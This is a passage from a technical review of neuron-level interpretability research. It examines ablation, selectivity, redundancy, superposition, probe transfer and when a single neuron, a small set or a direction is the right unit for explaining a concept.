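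In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that overall performance was the wrong thing to measure. They removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that classified scenes into 365 categories. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 equally common categories lowers overall accuracy by just 0.06 points.

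Within a layer, removing a more selective unit tended to do less damage overall but more damage to the worst-affected category. Choosing the worst of 365 categories after the experiment makes any unit look more important than it is, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with random mixtures of units. The damage to the worst-affected categories was smaller. Selectivity only partly predicted which category would be worst affected. A classifier that used each unit's selectivity for all the categories identified the right one 38% of the time, far more often than chance.

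Two years later, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, took a different approach. Ablation removes a unit from a network that has already learned to work with it, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. They trained new networks with a modified loss:

loss = ordinary loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. Rewarding selectivity made the networks perform worse. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a moderate penalty lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. On CIFAR-10, a different network lost only about two points of accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 20.

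Penalizing selectivity in single units could shift it to mixtures of units instead. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the most selective mixtures. The selectivity of the mixtures they found had also fallen, although it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers.

An image network trained with a penalty on selectivity can work well with few selective units. This doesn't show that an ordinary network ignores its selective units, because the penalized networks had learned different solutions.

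Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found that the effect of penalising selectivity also depends on when the penalty starts. In larger networks trained on the full ImageNet, selectivity rose sharply during the first few passes through the data, then fell in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last block. Penalising selectivity in the early and middle layers from the start made the network significantly less accurate, while starting the penalty after five passes made little difference.

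Ranadive and colleagues also ablated units at different stages of training. In the early and middle layers, removing selective units did more damage early in training than later, but at every stage it did less damage than removing random units. In the last block, removing selective units did more damage than removing random ones. The selective units in the early and middle layers may therefore be left over from a stage when the network relied on them more. A ranking of neurons in a finished model could likewise include some that mattered mainly during training, though nobody in this line of work tested that on language models.

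### When removing a neuron changes nothing

Besides the French neurons, Gurnee and colleagues ablated neurons that responded to other contexts, such as US patent documents and Go code. Ablating each neuron again raised the loss in its own context and barely changed it elsewhere, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the increase.

Removing one neuron raised the loss on French by 8% in the smallest Pythia model but by only 0.2% in the largest. The number of neurons may explain the difference, since the largest model has 43 times as many and the effect was 40 times smaller. We would expect roughly this result if the same computation were spread over more neurons, but two models aren't enough to establish a rule.

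An average over all tokens may also hide a larger effect on a few of them, just as overall accuracy hid the damage to youth hostels. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that context neurons help distinguish different uses of the same token. Their Go neuron, for example, responds to "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages use that word. If 1% of tokens accounted for the whole 0.2% increase and started with about the average loss, their loss would have risen by 20%. Measuring those tokens separately would make the test much more sensitive.

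Neurons for facts about people gave a clearer null result. Removing them one at a time hardly affected how well the model classified people by gender, by occupation or by whether they were alive. Either the model had computed the fact earlier, or other neurons supplied the same information.

An example shows why one ablation can't distinguish these explanations. Suppose three neurons are each at 1 on French text and 0 otherwise, and the next layer treats a text as French if their sum is above 0.5. Removing any one neuron leaves a sum of 2, and removing any two leaves 1, so the output doesn't change in either case. Removing all three reduces the sum to 0, and the model no longer recognises French. Testing each neuron separately would therefore show no effect, even though the model depends completely on the group.

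Morcos and colleagues saw a similar pattern in small networks trained with dropout, a method that switches off random units during training. Training accuracy barely fell until they had removed a larger share of the units than dropout had. Beyond that point, it fell much faster in networks that had memorised random labels than in networks trained on real labels. They suggested that a network can withstand dropout by copying information to just enough units.

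Joint ablation removes a whole group of neurons at once. It is most informative when the researcher also removes each neuron separately and adds up the effects:

- If the joint effect is much larger than the sum, the neurons can probably substitute for one another.
- If the two are about equal, each neuron probably makes its own contribution.
- If the joint effect is smaller than the sum, the neurons may be steps in one chain, where breaking any step already does most of the damage.

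Llama's six neurons for words that follow "an" fit the first case. If removing all the neurons that respond to occupations together had a large effect, that would suggest they are redundant. If removing them all still changed nothing, it would be more likely that the model had computed the occupation elsewhere, provided the list of neurons was complete.

Getting a complete list is difficult, partly because a probe with few neurons tends to leave out neurons that duplicate the ones it uses. Gurnee and colleagues note that such a probe can therefore miss important neurons, and that finding them all requires iterative pruning. One way to do this is to find the best neurons, exclude them, train a new probe on the rest, and repeat until no probe predicts well. The researcher can then ablate all the neurons found.

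The same problem may have affected Antverg and Belinkov's comparison of rankings. GAUSSIAN tends to leave out copies of neurons it has already chosen, which makes the probe more efficient but may leave many copies untouched when its top neurons are shifted. Those copies would still encode the original gender or tense, making the intervention less effective. PROBELESS ranks neurons by mean difference, which places copies next to each other, so the intervention changes them together. This would give PROBELESS a further advantage unrelated to the size of the shift, although nobody has tested this explanation directly.

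Researchers can rarely test every combination of neurons. Twenty candidates form 190 pairs and more than a million groups, so researchers usually remove neurons cumulatively, from the top of a ranking down. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos describe an example from image networks. Removing single units confirmed that selective units were no more important than others, but removing several at a time suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial. They think redundancy may explain the difference.

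Zhou and colleagues also removed units cumulatively, each time choosing the one that most reduced accuracy on a particular category. Accuracy on that category fell by an average of 28 percentage points after five units and more than 40 after ten, while removing random units made almost no difference. These figures show how concentrated the damage can be, but they don't test a ranking, because the units were chosen for the damage they caused. A fair test would be to choose neurons by their scores on one set of examples and measure the damage on another.

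The comparison with random neurons matters more as the group grows, because removing enough neurons will damage almost any ability. The random neurons should come from the same layers and have similar activity, and the researcher should also measure unrelated abilities. Even ablating the whole group together can have little more effect than removing random neurons, as with Gemma's hallucination neurons.

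### Removing the neurons for literary style

A more recent experiment appears to show that removing highly ranked neurons can improve what they detect. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Atomic Literary Styling*, compared Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* with imitations by GPT-4. Enkhbayar averaged the activations of 32,768 MLP neurons in GPT-2 Medium, a model from 2019, over each chunk of text and ranked the neurons by the absolute value of their standardized difference, d. Enkhbayar then set highly ranked neurons to zero while the model wrote new text.

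Removing the top neuron in one layer lowered a score for literary style by 13.4%, and removing five lowered it by 8.0%. But removing ten raised it by 10.8%, and removing 50 raised it by 25.7%, from 0.793 to 0.997. Enkhbayar concluded that neurons responding to literary prose may interfere with writing it.

This is possible in principle because the ranking describes how neurons behave when the model reads a finished text, while the ablation measures what they do when the model writes. For instance, a neuron could respond to short words and make the model less likely to produce another one. Such a neuron would have a high d for a text full of short words, and removing it would make the model write more of them.

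However, the experiment is weak evidence for that explanation. The style score combined only the use of short words, sentence length and the number of commas, so a badly written text could score well. The paper also doesn't report the effect of removing random neurons, and removing any 50 neurons in that layer might have raised the score.

Another result in the paper strengthens this suspicion. Enkhbayar multiplied the activations of 20 Melville-preferring neurons per layer by 2.5. The share of short words rose from 38.2% to 46.1%, the average sentence grew from 18.4 to 21.8 words, and commas became more common. All three ingredients of the style score moved in the direction the paper treats as more literary, yet silencing 50 highly ranked neurons also raised the score. The simplest explanation is that the score responds to disturbance in general, though the two interventions didn't use exactly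 the same neurons.

The ranking is also doubtful. About 83% of the neurons differed significantly between the two sets of texts, compared with the 5% that chance would produce at the same threshold. Melville and GPT-4 differ in vocabulary, spelling and much else, so a high d alone can't show that a neuron responds to literary style. The text chunks also overlapped, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The paper's text puts the largest d at about 1.4, but its tables put it at 3.12. The neuron whose removal did the most harm isn't among the 20 highest-ranked neurons in the paper's list, although the experiment was supposed to test the top ten.

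A convincing test would use several authors and match the human and AI texts by subject. It would compare the effects of changing the selected neurons with those of changing random neurons from the same layer, and ask readers to judge the results without knowing which neurons had been changed.

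## Deciding whether one neuron is the right unit

A ranking always puts some neuron first, even if no single neuron carries the concept. If a model spreads a concept over several neurons, different methods may rank different ones highest, even if every measurement is correct. In that case, a better unit may be a small set of neurons or a direction, which is a weighted mixture of all the neurons in a layer. The weights of a linear probe define one such direction.

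### Superposition, unions and combinations

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts have to share dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example with two concepts and one neuron. The neuron's activation is 1 when only the first concept is present, −1 when only the second is, and 0 otherwise.

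Suppose each concept is present in 1% of texts, independently of the other. A probe that predicts the first concept whenever the activation is above 0.5 has no false positives and misses only the 1% of occurrences where the second concept cancels the first, so someone who measures only accuracy will think the neuron is dedicated to the first concept. Measuring the correlation between the activation and the first concept would prevent this mistake. The correlation is only 0.71, however rare the concepts are, because half of the neuron's variance comes from the second concept.

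More often, several neurons represent a concept together. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in the same layer that fired on "social security" and mostly did not fire when only one of the two words appeared. Each neuron also fired on many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. But the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed.

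To see why adding helps, suppose a phrase makes up 0.1% of a text, and each of three neurons fires on every occurrence and, independently, on 5% of everything else. Only 2% of each neuron's firings are on the phrase. But all three fire together on only 0.0125% of other tokens, so the phrase is present 89% of the time that all three fire. Phrases are well suited to sharing neurons because a token can complete only one two-word phrase, so two phrases never activate a shared neuron on the same token.

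In a union, a broad concept consists of narrower ones that each have their own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for athletes in different sports. If three such neurons each fire for a third of all athletes and nobody else, each has perfect precision for "athlete" but 33% recall. The ranking of such neurons mostly reflects how common each sport is in the dataset. The basketball neuron ranks above the hockey neuron if the dataset has more basketball players.

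A combination requires several concepts at once, as in Gurnee and colleagues' example of a living female soccer player. A model could represent this with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for playing soccer. The ranking of these neurons depends heavily on the negative examples. If the negative examples are all living men who play soccer, the gender neuron predicts perfectly and the soccer neuron does no better than chance. If they are living women in other professions, the order reverses.

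| | One neuron alone | Neurons active on a positive example | What else activates each neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | High recall, low precision | Most or all of the set | Unrelated things |
| Union | Low recall, high precision | Usually one | Little or nothing |
| Combination | High recall, low precision | All of the set | Inputs with only some of the required properties |

Checking whether neurons fire together separates the first two cases. Each athlete's name activates only one of the sport neurons, so they form a union, while the "social security" neurons fire together. But as Gurnee and colleagues point out, this check can't identify a combination, because a combination's neurons also fire together on every positive example. Researchers have to look at what else activates each neuron. A neuron that also fires on male soccer players is probably part of a combination, and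 one that also fires on "prime factors" is probably in superposition. The first check also assumes that all the neurons are in one layer, although a model can build a concept across several.

The parts can be hard to name even after they are found. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports that two sparse autoencoder features can jointly express a concept that neither one represents. A language model described one such overlap as farming terms, but the feature that best fitted this description in the researchers' scheme responded to everyday nouns in German, French, Spanish and Portuguese. In 24 of 37 pairs, the best-fitting feature was a third, much larger one. About half of the third features that the language model judged had an unrelated meaning.

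### Accurate neurons that respond mainly to something else

A probe on a single neuron can be very accurate even when the neuron has little to do with the concept. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested 1,500 two-word phrases and found that single MLP neurons detected them with an average AUC of 0.988. But the text that activated each selected neuron most strongly contained the phrase in close to 0% of cases. Units in a transcoder, a learned replacement for an MLP layer with many more units, each rarely active, passed the same check for 75.6% of phrases.

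Both results can be true when a phrase is rare. The hypothetical neuron above, with a precision of 2%, would have an AUC of 0.975. A neuron that fails the check doesn't respond mainly to the phrase, but it could still be part of a set that represents it. The "social security" neurons might well fail, since other phrases activate them more strongly, even though the three together identify the phrase.

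Looking only at the strongest activations can also make a neuron seem simpler than it is. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder units at their highest activations, but clearly harder than transcoder units across their full range. Gurnee and colleagues describe an extreme case, a neuron in Pythia 70M that fired on a great variety of phrases, even though 16 of its 20 strongest activations in a sample of 10 billion tokens were on German words beginning with "Schönhe".

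A small set of neurons can have a clearer meaning than any of its members. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 are active, and none of them is dedicated to red. The transcoder has units that mix two to four neurons and respond only to red. A neuron's activations that occur when such a unit is also active form a cluster separate from its unrelated activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard this as preliminary evidence, because they studied only one simple prompt in detail.

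### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a layer is in superposition. Shi and colleagues show that rotating the axes has the same effect. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two concepts, French and legal text. One neuron's activation is the sum of the two concepts and the other's is French minus legal:

| Text | First neuron | Second neuron | Sum of the neurons |
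|---|---|---|---|
| French and legal | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| French only | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Legal only | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the four kinds of text are equally common, either neuron alone can identify French with at most 75% accuracy, while their sum always identifies it correctly. The layer has as many dimensions as concepts, so each concept could have had its own neuron, but the concepts are in directions that don't line up with the neurons.

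This matters most for dimensions of attention heads and hidden states, because no nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many dimensions of the MLP's output as MLP neurons to reproduce the model's choice between singular and plural verbs, although the output is a linear mixture of those neurons. Rankings of attention-head dimensions may therefore disagree because of the choice of axes, even without superposition.

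### Retrieving domain names and IP addresses

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (October 2026) compares single dimensions with whole attention heads. The researchers gave five language models short records containing a website's domain name and its IP address (its numerical internet address), then asked for one of the two. The negative examples asked for the site's category, the meaning of "IP" or the answer to a sum.

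The researchers first ablated the heads one at a time and kept those that mattered more for retrieving a domain or address than for the other questions. After further filtering, between one and nine of each model's 128 to 1,152 heads remained. The researchers call each output dimension of a head a neuron, and ranked the neurons in the remaining heads in two ways.

The ablation ranking sets one neuron to zero at every token and measures how far the log-probability of the correct answer's first token falls. The information-gain ranking leaves the model unchanged, sorts each neuron's activations at the last token into eight bins, and computes the mutual information between the bin and the question's label, either network record or sum.

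The researchers then trained linear probes on the top neuron from the ablation ranking and on all the selected heads. For comparison, they also trained probes on 20 randomly drawn dimensions of the same head. All the scores in the table are AUCs on held-out examples from the original data:

| Model | Top neurons in the two rankings | Top neuron by ablation | Random neurons, average | Whole heads |
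|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Same neuron | 1.000 | 0.727 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Different heads | 1.000 | 0.680 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Same head, different neurons | 1.000 | 0.748 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Same head, different neurons | 0.969 | 0.675 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | Same head, different neurons | 0.665 | 0.633 | 1.000 |

The rankings agreed on the top neuron in only one of five models. In three of the other four, the neuron chosen by ablation still predicted very well, so several neurons probably carry the same information. The comparison also considers only first place, so two rankings that merely swapped their first and second neurons would count as disagreeing. The information-gain ranking used only sums as negative examples, and these are easy to tell from questions about a record. Many neurons may separate the two almost perfectly, in which case tiny differences would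 decide which one ranks first.

In Qwen3-8B, the neuron chosen by ablation was no better than a random one, although the head that contains it was a perfect detector. The researchers conclude that the head needs most of its 128 dimensions acting together, but their evidence doesn't establish this. The AUCs of the random neurons had a standard deviation of 0.148. If the rest of the head varies as much, a few of its dimensions probably have AUCs above 0.9, and the ablation ranking may have missed them.

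Ablation may also have had little measurable effect in this model. Qwen3-8B was almost certain of the correct answer, and when the researchers replaced the head's whole output at the last token with its output for a different question, the answer's log-probability fell by 0.000 to three decimal places. The reverse change, inserting the head's output into a prompt that asked something else, roughly tripled the probability of the address or domain. The head can evidently help supply the answer, but the model can do without it at the last token, perhaps because other heads supply the same information. If removing one dimension has an even smaller effect than replacing the whole head, the ranking of dimensions within the head could be mostly noise.

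### Transfer to new data

Good results on held-out examples didn't carry over to another source. The researchers tested the finished probes, without retraining, on 500 records from an independent collection of internet hostnames and on 500 trivia questions:

| Model | Top neuron, original data | Top neuron, new data | Whole heads, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.000 | 0.535 | 1.000 |
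| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.000 | 0.285 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1.000 | 0.866 | 0.995 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.969 | 0.463 | 0.971 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.665 | 0.422 | 1.000 |

The whole-head probes kept an AUC of at least 0.971, while the single-neuron probes fell below 0.5 in three models. Even in Qwen3.5-4B, the only model in which the rankings chose the same neuron, the single-neuron probe's AUC fell from 1.000 to 0.535.

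An AUC below 0.5 means the probe tends to give trivia questions higher scores than questions about network records. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on questions about a record and 1 on the original negatives, but 5 on trivia questions, perhaps because it responds to any question that asks for a name. Its AUC is then 1 on the original data and 0 on the new data. A probe on the whole head can use other dimensions to tell the two kinds of question apart.

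The positives and negatives both came from new sources, so we can't tell from the AUC alone which change caused the failure. Scoring the old positives against the new negatives, and the new positives against the old negatives, would separate the two effects. The whole-head probes also had far more input, since they read two to nine heads in every model except Qwen3-8B.

The study also covers only one main task, with a single run per model, so we don't know how much the top neuron would change if the researchers repeated the search. They didn't test ablating several neurons together, and doing so could help distinguish a signal spread across the head from one that several neurons duplicate.

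The whole-head probes were sensitive to wording too. In both Gemma models, they flagged every question asking for a website's IP address or domain, even when the prompt contained no record, despite a held-out AUC of 1.000. The Qwen probes flagged none of these. Across ten more realistic prompts and five models, the probes flagged all 25 positive cases but also 13 of the 25 negative ones. Four of the five probes flagged a question about a flight's gate number. These heads may therefore respond more generally to finding a short piece of text in the prompt, not just to network information.

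### When one neuron is enough

Some concepts seem to have their own neuron. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) describes "entity cells", MLP neurons in early layers that each respond to one particular entity.

In Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing the neurons tied to an entity stopped the model from recalling facts about that entity. Activating just one of them was often enough to make the model recall such facts, and activating more helped only slightly. The same neurons responded to aliases, acronyms, misspellings and names in other languages, so they don't just detect a particular string of tokens. Six other models also had candidate neurons, but the evidence from interventions there was weaker and less consistent.

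Grammaticality is nearly the opposite case. Wang and colleagues found that random sets of hidden-state dimensions predicted it fairly well, though the dimensions selected by LASSO, a linear fit with an L1 penalty, did better.

A single direction could produce both results. If ungrammatical sentences shift the hidden state along a direction that isn't aligned with the axes, nearly every dimension moves a little. Randomly chosen dimensions would then predict grammaticality somewhat, and the dimensions that move most would predict it better, even if the model doesn't use them as separate units. Wang and colleagues compared their neurons only with other neurons. That comparison can't test this explanation, but a random-basis baseline could.

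The layers LASSO selected from are also a poor guide to where the information is. It selected neurons from many layers, especially the last, but single-layer probes generally did best on the middle layers. The hidden state is a running sum, so each layer repeats much of the previous one, and LASSO can select neurons with similar information from several layers.

### Choosing between a neuron, a small set and a direction

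The choice depends partly on the purpose. Reading a whole head costs hardly more than reading one neuron, so someone who only wants a detector has little reason to risk the failures in the network study. For an explanation or an edit, a single neuron is worth looking for, and these checks help to decide whether to stop there:

1. Plot held-out accuracy against the number of neurons, with the same curve for random neurons and for neurons selected after a random rotation. If one neuron does about as well as the whole layer, it is a good candidate. If accuracy levels off after a few neurons, try a small set. If it is still rising after hundreds, a direction is more suitable, but the label may also be wrong. Gurnee and colleagues needed about 1,024 neurons to detect false statements with 90% accuracy, and they suspected that the probe was detecting a reaction to unexpected endings instead of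 falsehood.
2. Read examples from the neuron's whole range of activations in ordinary text. If most of them have nothing to do with the concept, don't name the neuron after it, however high its AUC.
3. For a small set, record which neurons fire on each positive example and what else activates them. Describe a union or a combination by its parts. In superposition, only the set as a whole has the meaning.
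4. Test the neuron, the set and the direction on data from another source without retraining, and change the positives and negatives separately.
5. Fit a direction again on different examples and check that it points roughly the same way. Directions learned without labels need this check too. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders that differed only in their random starting points. Of about 130,000 units in one, only about 16,500 had a close match in the other, and two thirds of those corresponded to single neurons.
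6. Intervene on the whole set or direction, not just on single neurons.
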